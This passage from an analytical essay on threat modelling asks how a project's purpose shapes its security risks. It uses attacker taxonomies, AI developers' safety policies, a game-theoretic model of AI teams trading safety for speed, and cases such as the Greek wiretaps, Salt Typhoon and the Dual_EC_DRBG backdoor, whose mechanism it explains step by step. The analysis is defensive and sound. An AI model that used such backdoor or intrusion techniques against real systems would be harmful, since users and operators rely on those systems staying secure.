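But the tiers partly depend on how much an attacker wants the weights, even though RAND leaves out why. An intelligence agency's operation may belong in tier 4 if it is routine and in tier 5 if the agency makes it a top priority. RAND likewise puts capable hacker groups in tier 2 when they carry out untargeted or lower-priority attacks. It also scored how feasible each attack method was for each tier, and those scores include whether the attacker would be willing to accept the costs and risks.

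This approach can miss differences between attackers in the same tier. Tier 3 groups terrorists, industrial spies and resentful employees because defending against each requires a similar investment, but RAND says the specific measures overlap only partly. Its recommended protection combines all of them, so a company with good reason to worry only about its own staff could manage with fewer. Some of the difference in measures comes from access rather than motive, since an employee is already inside the building.

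A single scale also treats different kinds of strength as if they rose together. RAND acknowledges this simplification. OASIS instead records skill and resources separately, because an attacker may have one without the other, as when a crime ring backs an incompetent attacker.

### Zhang's six attributes

James Zhang, a master's student at Tsinghua University, separates these strengths further in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. He wants AI developers to say exactly which attackers they have in mind when they test whether a model could help someone cause mass harm. His taxonomy has six attributes:

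| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | Types requests into an existing product | Achieves things the field thought impossible |
| Prior knowledge of the subject, such as biology | No relevant knowledge | Complete mastery |
| Organisation | One to four people sharing all the work | An institution of 100 or more |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large facilities built for the purpose |
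| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time | Less than a day | Six months or more |

Infrastructure has four tiers and the other five attributes have five each, which allows 12,500 different profiles. All six attributes are capacities because Zhang decided in advance to classify attackers by the capacities that would help them do harm with AI. He therefore left out motive without testing whether it was useful.

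His evidence on money does show why motive is a poor guide to an attacker's capacity. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The stabbing of a British member of parliament in 2010 cost the attacker about $75 at most. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, spent roughly $69 million in today's money on making the nerve gas sarin. Ideology played a part in both the stabbing and the cult's work on sarin, but the cult spent about 900,000 times as much.

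Zhang's figures for time are less certain. Only 272 of the 1,360 terrorism cases in his main source had usable information about planning. For hacking, he uses the number of days intruders spent inside a system before anyone detected them, a median of 14 in 2025. That isn't the same as how long an attacker is willing to work, because it leaves out preparation and may end when the defender notices. He recognises the mismatch and uses the data only as a rough guide.

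Motive comes up again when Zhang fills in his taxonomy with sample profiles. One is a radicalised biology graduate who works alone for months with little money. Another is a gang of five criminals with more money and better technical skills. The gang wants a quick payoff, which explains one of its six ratings, a short time horizon. If the same five people wanted revenge, they might persist for much longer.

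The profiles lead to different tests. For the graduate, who already knows the biology, Zhang suggests using participants with similar training to test whether a model helps with planning. For the gang, he suggests several sessions that test whether the model can supply knowledge about a target. Neither test requires participants who share the attacker's beliefs or greed. A profile should specify capacity if the question is whether a model would help a person with certain skills and resources.

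### How AI developers describe attackers

Zhang also read the published safety policies of twelve AI developers, as they stood on 21 April 2026. He collected every description of an attacker in connection with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The descriptions mostly concern skill and resources:

| Developer | Example of how its policy describes an attacker |
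|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking |
| Anthropic | Moderately resourced teams backed by experts |
| Google DeepMind | Well-resourced state actors |
| Magic | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power |
| Microsoft | An expert with a doctorate in a related field |

Magic's description is unusually precise. Many others use terms such as "well-resourced" without defining them, so two companies could test for very different attackers while appearing to use the same standard. The policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no particular attacker for either kind of harm. Major developers that release their models' weights, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly published no such descriptions, even though they can't withdraw a model once people have copied it.

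The companies' published descriptions of attackers barely mention motive. OpenAI's policy mentions terrorists, which implies a political or social aim. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, refers in its policy to "a determined actor", which describes how hard someone tries but not why. Meta says it wants to model "competent, incentivized adversaries", but the passage Zhang quotes doesn't say what their incentives are. Companies may have fuller descriptions that they don't publish.

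Ignoring motive makes it harder to estimate how much risk a model creates from what it enables people to do. Suppose a model enables 100,000 more people to carry out a certain attack. If one in a million of them would want to, the expected number of new attackers is 0.1. If one in 10,000 would, it is 10. Testing the model can help estimate how many more people could carry out the attack, but only evidence about motives can help estimate what share of them would want to.

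### Decisions that depend on motive

Casey gives several reasons for including motive in a threat model, based on Intel's experience and months of internal discussion. He reports no trial in which teams that considered motive defended their systems better. He claims that defining threats consistently cuts the time spent on risk management by 60%, but he gives no details, and the figure concerns shared definitions in general rather than motive in particular.

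His main reason is that motive narrows the list of likely targets. Mobsters generally take what they can easily turn into cash, while people who want notoriety ignore anything that won't attract attention. This affects what the call company should protect. A mobster might want the account details in its summaries, while someone seeking fame might prefer to deface its public website, which encrypting the summaries wouldn't protect.

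Motive also affects how long a defender should stay alert. A spy with strong beliefs may work quietly for years, whereas a vandal may launch a dramatic attack and soon lose interest. A company that deletes its access logs after 30 days will probably still have the records it needs to investigate a vandal, but it may have lost the earliest evidence of a spy. Keeping logs longer costs money and creates another store of sensitive data, so the company has a reason to ask which attacker is more likely.

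A defender can sometimes make an asset less attractive instead of harder to reach. If a company's laptops lock permanently when stolen, a thief can't sell them for much. This won't deter a saboteur, because the company still loses the laptops. Spare laptops would limit the damage from both attackers, but they wouldn't discourage the thief.

Knowing the motive may also let an organisation prevent an attack. Casey suggests offering counselling to a disgruntled employee before the situation becomes harmful. He also notes that medical bills or debts from addiction can lead an otherwise honest person to steal, so an employer might prevent some thefts by helping staff in financial trouble.

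Defending against coercion may require the opposite of what would deter a thief. A policy of dismissing anyone who leaks data might discourage an engineer who hopes to sell the weights. But if an engineer has already given a blackmailer one file and would lose their job by reporting it, they have a strong reason to stay quiet and hand over the next file.

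## The argument that a project's purpose shapes its risks

A blackmailer can demand the call company's recordings only because the company keeps them, and the founders decided to keep them for a reason. If that reason also influenced who can open the files and how much the founders spent on protecting them, a threat model should take it into account. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. A project's purpose decides what its members build, including what data they keep, whom they give access to and what abilities they seek.
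2. These choices decide which assets exist and which adversaries want them.
3. The purpose also decides how much risk, haste and secrecy the project accepts.
4. Early choices are costly to reverse.

The conclusion is that a threat model should begin by asking why the project exists.

This argument is a reconstruction, since the writers who defend its parts don't combine them. Langdon Winner, a political theorist who studies technology, is the main source for premises 1 and 4. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, defends versions of premises 3 and 4. Security specialists already rely on something close to premise 2 when they start from assets, as Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend, or use motive to predict targets, as Casey does.

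A team has a reason to ask about a project's purpose even if that purpose only makes some designs and some attackers more likely, so "decides" is a stronger word than necessary.

### Winner's bridges

Winner (1980) argues in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that a design can serve a purpose beyond the object's ordinary use. His best-known example is about 200 low bridges over the parkways on Long Island, New York. Some leave only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too low for the twelve-foot buses of the time. Robert Moses, who oversaw much of New York's road and park building, had them built. Following Robert Caro's biography of Moses, Winner says that Moses wanted to keep buses off the parkways, and so keep the poor and black New Yorkers who relied on public transport away from places such as Jones Beach.

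Joerges (1999) replies in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* that the story is wrong. American parkways generally banned buses and lorries, so Moses could hardly have admitted buses even if he had wanted to. People could also reach Long Island's beaches by ordinary roads, and a railway had served the island since 1877. Civil engineers told Joerges that the ban and the cost of raising the bridges were enough to explain their height.

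Joerges also found that the evidence about Moses's motive came from two interviews, given long after the event. One was with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer whom Moses had told to build low. The other was with Lee Koppelman, a planner who measured a couple of the bridges and inferred the motive from their height. Joerges still calls Moses an "undemocratic scoundrel" and accepts that he blocked a railway branch to Jones Beach, though not everyone agrees that prejudice was the reason.

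The historian Thomas Campanella later measured the bridges for *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)* (2017). He compared the 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the time, according to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*. Newsday's *Biden plan engenders debate over infrastructure and racism* reports that Moses's bridges were usually at least a foot lower. Their eastbound clearance averaged 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, and four were under eight feet, according to NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*.

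These measurements make Shapiro's account more believable, because the bus ban applied to the other parkways too and can't by itself explain why Moses's bridges were lower. But the measurements don't show what Moses was thinking. On a road that already banned buses, a low bridge would matter only if someone later lifted the ban. That was possible, since one parkway near Washington admitted buses after heated debate, according to Joerges. The other routes to the beaches are still a good reason to doubt that the bridges kept many people away.

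Winner (2020) keeps the example in *The whale and the reactor* but now places the bridges on the Long Island Expressway, which Joerges describes as a separate motorway that Moses built alongside the parkways.

A Chicago factory provides a better case for premise 1. In the mid-1880s, Cyrus McCormick's company installed new moulding machines at an estimated cost of $500,000. They made worse castings than the old process, at a higher cost. Winner, drawing on the historian Robert Ozanne, explains that McCormick wanted to remove the skilled workers who had organised a union. The company abandoned the machines after three years, by which time the union was gone. An analyst who assumed that McCormick wanted cheaper castings would have missed the threat to the workers.

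### Similar designs under different purposes

The dispute over the bridges shows a weakness in premise 1. An official who wanted to exclude the poor and an official who wanted a cheap, pretty road could both have built low bridges. If different purposes can produce the same design, knowing the purpose may add little to an inspection of the design itself.

Joerges goes further and argues that the power of a built object lies in people's rights to own, use and control it, and only rarely in its shape. On this view, an analyst should study who has permission to do what, and expect those permissions to change. He claims that attempts to control people through buildings fail in almost every case, but admits in a footnote that specific examples are "peculiarly difficult" to give.

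His point works well for a recording that a company has already made, because a manager can later change the rule that only nurses may open it. But if the company never made the recording, no later manager can give anyone access to it. Premise 1 is therefore most convincing where the purpose determines whether an asset exists.

Someone who compares only the components of two systems can also miss important differences in their design. Winner cites research by the historian David Noble on two kinds of automated machine tools. Their basic components were similar, but the choice between them affected how much power managers and workers had on the shop floor.

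Some technologies need much the same controls whatever their purpose. Winner says that an atom bomb needs a strict chain of command under any government because it is too dangerous to handle otherwise. Likewise, a charity and an army that held the weights of a dangerous AI model would both need to restrict who could copy the weights, even if they used the model for very different things.

### One transcription model, three charters

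Suppose that three organisations license the same model for transcribing telephone calls. One wants to provide captions for deaf callers, another to coach salespeople, and the third to help police listen secretly to suspects. If each builds only what its charter requires, the threats differ as follows:

| | Captions for deaf callers | Sales coaching | Covert police interception |
|---|---|---|---|
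| Data kept | The text of the current call, deleted when it ends | Recordings, transcripts and each employee's sales results | Suspects' calls, kept as evidence, and a list of the numbers to intercept |
| Privileged users | The caller, for their own call, and a few engineers | Managers and coaches, for everybody's calls | Selected officers and telephone company technicians |
| Likely attackers | Fraudsters and abusive relatives | Fraudsters, rival companies and resentful employees | Criminal gangs, foreign spies and corrupt officers |
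| Worst loss | A death after captions fail during an emergency call | A leak of the whole archive | The murder of an informant after the list leaks |

A deaf caller needs the words on the screen almost immediately and doesn't need a recording afterwards. The caption service can therefore delete nearly everything, leaving little for thieves to steal. Its most dangerous attackers want to interfere with a live call. For example, a fraudster might alter a caption in which the bank warns the caller not to transfer any money. Reliability also matters more here than for the other two organisations, since a deaf caller can't listen to the call instead.

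A coach needs to compare hundreds of calls, including old ones, to learn what successful salespeople do differently, so the company keeps recordings for months and lets managers search all of them. Fraudsters want the card numbers customers read out. A rival wants to know which offers persuade people to buy, and an employee whose pay depends on the scores may want to change them. An outage would delay some coaching sessions but probably wouldn't hurt anyone.

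The police system has to stay hidden from its targets. This removes a useful safeguard, because customers can't report suspicious activity on their lines if they can't see it. An intruder who took over the system could use the same concealment to listen to people the police had never targeted. A corrupt officer could also add a former partner's number to the list of targets. The secrecy that protects investigations therefore makes independent checks on the officers more important.

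The amount of data an intruder could steal can differ greatly between projects. Suppose the caption service and the coaching company each handle 1,000 six-minute calls a day, spread evenly over ten hours. That is 6,000 minutes of calls in 600 minutes, so about ten calls are in progress at any moment. An intruder who copied everything on the caption service's servers would get parts of about ten conversations. If the coaching company keeps its recordings for 250 working days, the same intruder would get 250,000 recordings there. The police might hold far fewer recordings, but a stolen list of 30 telephone numbers could be enough to get someone killed.

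The model has the same weaknesses in all three systems. If doctored training data makes it get a name wrong, it will do so for a deaf caller, a salesperson and a suspect. A threat model that covered only the shared model would therefore look much the same under each charter. The purpose affects the data, permissions and people around the model.

The table also assumes that each organisation keeps only the data its purpose requires. The caption service might keep recordings to improve its accuracy, and its risks would then start to resemble the coaching company's. An analyst can use a charter to predict what a system should contain, but still has to check the servers to find out what it does contain.

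### Attackers who don't care about the purpose

Many attackers never learn what a project is for. A ransomware gang can scan the internet for servers with a known flaw and attack every one it finds, including those of the caption service, the coaching company and the police. RAND's lowest tier of attacks includes untargeted attempts of this kind. If such attempts make up most of the attacks a company faces, its purpose won't reveal much about who will attack it.

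This objection weakens the half of premise 2 about adversaries but not the half about assets, because a system's purpose affects the harm an attack does even if the attacker doesn't know that purpose. Suppose the gang has the same 1% chance each year of breaking into each of the caption service and the coaching company. If it copies files, the coaching company's customers suffer most. If it locks the servers, the greater danger is to deaf callers, who may be unable to call an ambulance.

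An analyst can handle this by keeping two lists. The first would cover flaws that any attacker might use, such as an old password or an unpatched server, and would be nearly identical for all three organisations. The second would cover attackers who want something that only this project has. A small caption service may have only fraudsters and abusive relatives on its second list, so it could reasonably spend most of its security budget on the first.

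### Yudkowsky's drone company

Yudkowsky presents his case in an invented conversation, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017). Amber has invested in a company that has raised $100 million to build drones that will buy and sell goods in poor countries. The head of the project, Mr Topaz, plans to think about security only after he has a working prototype and a small market. Amber finds this reasonable, since nobody yet knows exactly what will need protecting, but Coral, a security expert, thinks the project is doomed.

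Coral's main reason is that developers can't add security to a finished system the way they might add a password screen. They have to secure every part an attacker can reach, every part those parts interact with, and so on. This forces them to build less. Her example is OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, which she says can't do a tenth of what the more popular Ubuntu does.

Security also takes time. Coral estimates that a secure version of a novel product takes at least two more years or 50% more development time, whichever is less. A one-year project would need at least 18 months, and a ten-year project at least 12 years. She adds that a better method of working can't remove this disadvantage, because if everyone has the same tools, a team can always work faster by taking less care.

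The third problem is authority. Yudkowsky uses "security mindset" to mean an unusual ability to find the shaky assumptions behind a claim that a system is safe. He distinguishes it from "ordinary paranoia", which is enough to guard against familiar attacks. An outside adviser with this ability would have to win an argument every time security required a sacrifice. Coral therefore thinks such a person needs at least co-founder status, which a company is much more likely to grant at the beginning than later.

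The conversation is an argument, not evidence about real companies. Coral puts the odds against Topaz at a million to one, but that figure illustrates her pessimism and doesn't come from data. She also makes a large exception for software that is offline, handles no money or valuable data and can't injure anyone. In that case, she thinks it may be sensible to fix faults as they appear.

The drone company is an awkward example for premise 3 because its purpose is good. Topaz's investors hope to help poor countries, but Topaz is rushing because he fears a competitor will reach the market first and misuse the drones. A good purpose can therefore be a reason to rush. An analyst who heard only about helping poor countries might expect Topaz to be careful.

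### Six requirements for an AI project

Yudkowsky (2022), in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, applies similar ideas to projects that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He wrote the document in November 2017. It lists six things that a good project needs:

- leaders who can be trusted with control of the technology
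- the ability to keep research secret, which he calls closure
- security strong enough to prevent theft
- a credible commitment to the common good
- a technical leader who understands how hard it is to make an AI system's aims match people's, and who has real authority
- enough resources to stay at least a year ahead of less careful projects

He grades each one. Security is "token" if random people can't wander through the building, "improving" if "your little brother" can't steal the work, and "adequate" if a major government couldn't secretly steal it without an unusual effort.

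Only the commitment to the common good is a purpose in the ordinary sense, and Yudkowsky says a mission statement isn't enough to establish it. On his account, then, a project with an excellent purpose can still fail because an intelligence agency steals its code or its board overrules its engineers.

A project's purpose still affects how demanding its other requirements are. Yudkowsky wants secrecy because he expects that stolen code for a powerful AI could quickly lead to catastrophe. A company that makes captions doesn't need guards with security clearance. People who doubt his forecast will also doubt that an AGI project needs so much secrecy.

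Pistono and Yampolskiy take nearly the opposite view of secrecy. They argue that closed software and the absence of an oversight board are ideal conditions for someone who wants to build a malevolent AI, though they concede that published code could also help criminals. An outsider can't tell from secrecy alone whether a project is run by careful people preventing theft or dangerous people avoiding inspection.

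### A race between AI teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how competition affects caution. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random from 0 to µ with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

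Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who builds the AI, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If two hostile teams (*e* = 1, µ = 1) don't know their own or each other's capability and both choose total safety, each has a 50% chance of success. If one team cuts its safety to 0.75, its chance of winning rises to about 72%, and its chance of winning with an AI that works rises to 0.72 × 0.75, or 54%. That is better than the 50% it would have by staying safe, so the other team has a reason to cut its own safety too.

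The cuts stop at a Nash equilibrium, a point where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. To find it, suppose a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*:

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), which equals *se*, so the gain is *εse*/µ.
- It would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those it now runs an extra risk *ε* of disaster, so the loss is *ε*/*n*.

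At the equilibrium the two are equal:

*se*/µ = 1/*n*, which means *s* = µ/(*en*)

If this gives a number above 1, the teams choose total safety. For the two hostile teams, *s* = 1/(1 × 2) = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team has a 25% chance of success, half what it would have had if both had chosen total safety.

If the enmity falls to 0.5, the formula gives *s* = 1 and the risk disappears. Cutting safety to 0.75 would now lower a team's expected value from 0.75 to about 0.68, because the team places some value on a safe win by its rival.

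Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know more. With two teams and µ = 1, the chances of disaster are:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

At both levels of enmity, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But at an enmity of 0.5, the risk is lower when teams know everyone's capability than when each knows only its own. When teams know everyone's capability, the stronger team's lead limits how safe it can be. At full enmity, its safety level equals its lead, which averages one third. Although ignorance of capabilities lowers the risk in the race, Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can also make it harder for teams to trust each other and reach an agreement.

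### What a founder's purpose can change in the race

Of the model's variables, enmity is the closest to a project's founding purpose. Founders who want safe AI to exist, whoever builds it, have an enmity near 0, while founders who mainly want to beat a rival have an enmity near 1. The fall from 50% to 0% in the first row of the table therefore supports premise 3. But that result assumes that both teams become less hostile, whereas founders can choose only their own project's purpose.

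Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could have different levels of enmity, but they don't work out the results. Suppose one team has an enmity of 0 and the other an enmity of 1, with µ = 1 and no knowledge of anyone's capability. The first team keeps its safety at 1. The hostile team's chance of success is then *s*(1 − *s*²/2), which is highest when *s* is about 0.82. At that level the hostile team wins two races in three, but the total chance of disaster is about 12%, so changing one team's purpose has removed most of the danger.

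Incentives can still outweigh purpose. With five teams at the lower enmity of 0.5, and the same lack of knowledge, the formula gives *s* = 1/(0.5 × 5) = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%, higher than for two fully hostile teams. If µ rises to 2, so that capability matters more and cutting corners helps less, even two fully hostile teams choose total safety. A founder has little control over the number of competitors or the nature of the technology.

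These results depend on several assumptions:

- The first AI is so powerful that coming second is worth nothing except through goodwill towards the winner.
- Safety always slows a team down. A commenter on LessWrong's *ai arms race* page objects that teams may need at least some safety for their systems to be effective.
- Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.
- Every team considers a disaster equally bad.
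- Nobody regulates the race, and the teams can't make a binding agreement.

The call company's market doesn't meet the first of these, because several companies can sell transcription at once. Customers may also refuse to buy a product that keeps failing, so some kinds of caution help a company compete. The model better fits hidden dangers, such as a rare omission that customers don't notice until someone is hurt.

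For premise 3, this means a founder's stated purpose is weak evidence of caution when the founder faces strong rivals. A team assessing a project should ask what the project would do if a competitor released a similar product next month. If it would skip its safety tests, the team shouldn't rely on the charter's promise of careful development.

### Choices that are hard to reverse

Premise 4 comes from Winner's claim that people have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology. Equipment, investment and habit then fix their choices, and he says "the original flexibility vanishes for all practical purposes". He compares technologies to laws and the founding of states, which set a framework for later generations.

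His own examples suggest that the flexibility doesn't always vanish. American engineers had long built buses, pavements and buildings that many disabled people couldn't use, mostly through neglect, but began to redesign them after a campaign in the 1970s. Developers added electronic sorters to the mechanical tomato harvester after its basic form was complete, which changed how it affected the distribution of wealth in Californian farming. McCormick's company gave up its moulding machines within three years, though the union's members had already lost by then.

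Organisations can also learn security late. A reader's comment beneath Yudkowsky's conversation describes a medical equipment company that put one of its own developers in charge of security. After several years of attending hacker conferences, he became good at choosing experts to hire. The story is anonymous and the commenter says only that the company "got OK" at security, but it contradicts Coral's view that a company without the right founder can't recover. Yudkowsky seems to think reform is harder than starting again. In the 2017 document, he says the best way to get a serious project out of OpenAI would probably be to take suitable researchers and found a separate organisation.

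It therefore helps to consider how hard a project's choices would be to reverse. The call company can stop keeping recordings by changing a setting, though founders who planned to sell the archive would lose income. Rebuilding a system so that each clerk can see only certain files may take months. If the company publishes its model's weights and people copy them, it can't withdraw them. The earlier a team asks about purpose, the more it can do about choices that are slow or impossible to reverse.

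### When the purpose drifts

People can start using a system for a purpose that isn't in its charter. Suppose the caption service struggles to make money, and a call centre offers to pay for transcripts of its staff's calls. An engineer changes one setting, and the service starts keeping the text. Two years later it holds millions of transcripts and earns most of its income from sales coaching.

An analyst who relied on the original charter would expect the service to hold almost nothing worth stealing, and would underestimate how badly it protects the data it does hold. Its engineers designed the login system for callers who could see only their own live call, so it may have no way to limit what a manager can search and no record of who opened which transcript.

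This kind of purpose drift is a serious objection to relying on the founding purpose, but it doesn't refute premise 4. The caption service is in danger because its early choices about logins and records stayed in place after its business changed. If those choices had been easy to reverse, the engineers could have fixed them when they started keeping transcripts. Teams therefore have a reason to reconsider purpose whenever a project gains a new kind of customer, data or user.

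### Asking why a project exists

Even if all four premises are true, it doesn't follow that a team should ask about purpose first. The answer might be false or too vague to be useful. Shostack's opening question, "What are we working on?", already lets a team discuss goals, and a team with one afternoon might find more flaws by examining the system. Neither Winner nor Yudkowsky reports a test of the alternatives. Researchers could run one by giving two groups of analysts the same design, telling only one group the project's purpose, and comparing the threats each group finds.

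Asking about a project's purpose also fails to reveal harm that nobody wanted. The researchers who developed the tomato harvester did not want to concentrate the industry among fewer growers, according to two scholars whom Winner cites. But the number of Californian tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs by the late 1970s. An analyst who asked what the machine was for would have heard about cheaper tomatoes. To find the other effects, the analyst would have had to ask who already picked tomatoes and whether small farms could afford a machine that cost more than $50,000.

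Founders may also hide their purpose, as McCormick had reason to do. An analyst can still compare what the project has built with what its stated purpose requires. A caption service, for example, doesn't need a searchable archive. If it has one, the analyst should ask who wanted it, who can open it and what would happen if it leaked. The founders may have an innocent explanation, such as a plan to improve accuracy, but the archive is a target for thieves either way.

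## Security systems whose purpose decided their weaknesses

The caption service can avoid having an archive by deleting its transcripts, but American telephone companies cannot choose whether to support wiretaps. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires carriers to build their networks so that police with a court order can listen to a customer's calls. Because the law requires this function for a stated purpose, wiretapping is a good test of premises 1 and 2, that purpose decides what people build and that what they build decides which assets exist and who wants them.

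### The Greek wiretaps

In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, someone installed hidden software in Vodafone Greece's network and began tapping about 100 mobile phones. The targets included the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, peace activists, and an employee of the US embassy. In *The Athens Affair*, Prevelakis and Spinellis worked out how the intruders did it, mainly from testimony to a Greek parliamentary committee.

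Ericsson, a Swedish manufacturer, made Vodafone's switches, the computers that connect calls. In Ericsson's wiretapping system, software inside the switch copied a suspect's call to a police line, and the phone company's staff entered each warrant in a separate management program. The switch listed the taps that were running, and the management program listed the taps that staff had requested. An auditor could look for abuse by comparing the two lists, because a tap that appeared only on the switch's list was probably illegal.

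Vodafone had not bought the wiretapping option, but a software upgrade in early 2003 put the copying software into its switches without the management program. *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2006) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that an operator would have had to pay Ericsson millions of dollars to activate the feature. The intruders altered 29 of the roughly 1,760 blocks of code in a switch, activated the feature themselves, started taps directly, and sent a copy of each call to one of 14 "shadow" phones.

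Vodafone's network could therefore tap calls but had no list of warrants to check the taps against. Even with the management program, an audit might have missed the intruders, because their software hid the tapped numbers in its own part of the memory. The software also changed the commands technicians used to list running programs. Vodafone discovered the intrusion only because a switch began producing error messages about undelivered texts in January 2005, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate.

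Ericsson put the wiretapping software in its switches to comply with legal requirements, rather than for a purpose of Vodafone's own, according to IT World Canada's *A case of wiretapping gone awry*. The Greek decree setting out procedures for lawful interception took effect only on 10 March 2005, two days after Vodafone's chief executive ordered the intruders' software removed. To find the danger, an analyst would have had to ask about the purpose of each component, including those that came with an upgrade, as well as the purpose of the network.

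Another purpose, keeping calls connected, helped the intruders. Restarting a switch cuts off calls, including emergency calls, so Ericsson let engineers change the software while it was running. The intruders installed their code the same way. They also benefited because Vodafone encrypted calls only between a phone and the nearest base station, leaving them unencrypted inside the network. Prevelakis and Spinellis point out that encrypting a call all the way from one phone to the other would make legal wiretaps very difficult.

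Premise 2 fits this case less well. The prime minister's calls were worth hearing whether or not a switch could copy them, so the wiretapping software created neither the asset nor the motive for intercepting it. The software made the calls easier to intercept, which is closer to a vulnerability.

Purpose also doesn't explain how the intruders got in, or why Vodafone handled the discovery so badly. Nobody had identified the intruders when Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote in 2007, and they might have come from outside or had help from an employee. Vodafone probably warned them by removing the software immediately. It then lost access logs when it upgraded two servers, and destroyed the visitor books at one exchange under its usual policy on keeping records. The Register (2007) reports that Greek regulators fined Vodafone €76 million.

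Security researchers drew slightly different lessons from the affair. According to Spinellis's blog, Matt Blaze saw it as evidence that built-in wiretapping functions invite abuse. Steven Bellovin agreed but put more emphasis on logging and process, both of which Prevelakis and Spinellis had found badly lacking. If Bellovin is right, a carrier required to build in wiretap access can still remove much of the danger by keeping good records of who uses it.

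### Salt Typhoon

Twenty years after the Greek taps, the American government announced a much larger intrusion. In a joint statement on 13 November 2024, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) blamed hackers affiliated with China for breaking into several telecommunications companies (CISA, 2024). Security researchers call the group Salt Typhoon.

CISA and the FBI said the hackers stole customers' call records, got into the private communications of a limited number of people (mostly in government or politics), and copied some information that American police had requested under court orders.

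Officials did not say in that statement that the hackers had broken into the wiretapping systems themselves. Their wording is consistent with such a break-in, but it would also fit the theft of files where a carrier had stored its answers to court orders. Beyond Identity's *US Says China Conducted Massive Espionage Through Breached Telcos* reports that the campaign targeted the wiretapping systems, and the headline of Defense Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon’s Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers* says the hackers breached them.

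Either way, the carriers held this information because the police had asked for it. A foreign intelligence service could use a list of the people under surveillance to learn which of its spies the FBI suspected. This case supports premise 2 better than the Greek case does, because the list wouldn't exist without the wiretaps and it attracts an adversary who may have no interest in ordinary customers.

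The rest of the theft had less to do with wiretapping. Much of the stolen data consisted of call records, which telephone companies need for billing and for running their networks, and would have even if Congress had never passed CALEA. Officials told The Record that the hackers had taken vast amounts of data on where, when and with whom people communicated, and had intercepted audio and text in some cases. They also said the hackers probably still had access.

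In August 2025 CISA (2025), the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and foreign partners published an advisory on Chinese state-sponsored hacking that overlapped with Salt Typhoon. Defense Aerospace reports that the hacking affected more than 80 countries. The hackers had sought lasting access to transport, hotel and military networks as well as telecommunications, so a law about telephone wiretaps can't explain all of the attacks.

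The recommended defences also have little to do with wiretaps. CISA and its partners told organisations to fix flaws that attackers were known to exploit, collect their logs in one place and secure the devices at the edge of their networks. A company with no wiretapping function would need to do the same. Adversary Wire, an anonymous website, says many carriers' wiretapping systems are old and underfunded. If so, neglect is part of the explanation, since CALEA's purpose doesn't require carriers to use old equipment.

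### A random-number generator with unexplained constants

Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers, may contain a secret form of access, unlike the wiretap access that Congress created openly under CALEA. Encryption programs use random numbers to make keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys and read the messages. The US standards body NIST made Dual_EC_DRBG a standard in 2007 after the NSA had championed it, according to the trade magazine CIO. People suspect secret access partly because the NSA intercepts foreign communications.

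A generator of this kind starts from a secret number, called its state. At each step it uses the state to produce an output, which outsiders may see, and a new state, which they must not. Dual_EC_DRBG does this with two published constants, *P* and *Q*. Leaving out some details, if the current state is *s*:

- the output is *s* × *Q*
- the next state is *s* × *P*

Now suppose that *P* = *d* × *Q*, and that somebody knows *d*. That person can multiply the output by *d*:

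*d* × (*s* × *Q*) = *s* × (*d* × *Q*) = *s* × *P*

The result is the next state, which gives away every number the generator produces from then on.

For example, suppose *Q* is 5 and *d* is 3, so *P* is 15. If the secret state is 7, the output is 35 and the next state is 105. Someone who sees 35 and knows *d* can multiply 35 by 3 to get 105. With ordinary numbers, anyone could also find the secret state by dividing 35 by 5. But the real *P* and *Q* are points on an elliptic curve, where multiplying is easy but nobody knows a practical way to divide, so only someone who knows *d* can work out the next state. The standard also drops 16 binary digits from each output, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities.

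Whoever picks the constants can choose *Q* and *d* first and calculate *P* from them. Nobody else can tell from *P* and *Q* whether this happened. The designers could have removed the doubt by deriving both constants from a public text with a published procedure, which would have left them no way to choose a convenient *d*. The stated purpose doesn't require constants of unexplained origin, just as a caption service doesn't require a searchable archive.

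In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that unknown attackers had added code to the software of its NetScreen firewalls, which among other things encrypt traffic between a company's offices. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues (2016) found that the attackers had put an ordinary back door in the program that checks login passwords and had also replaced the value of *Q*.

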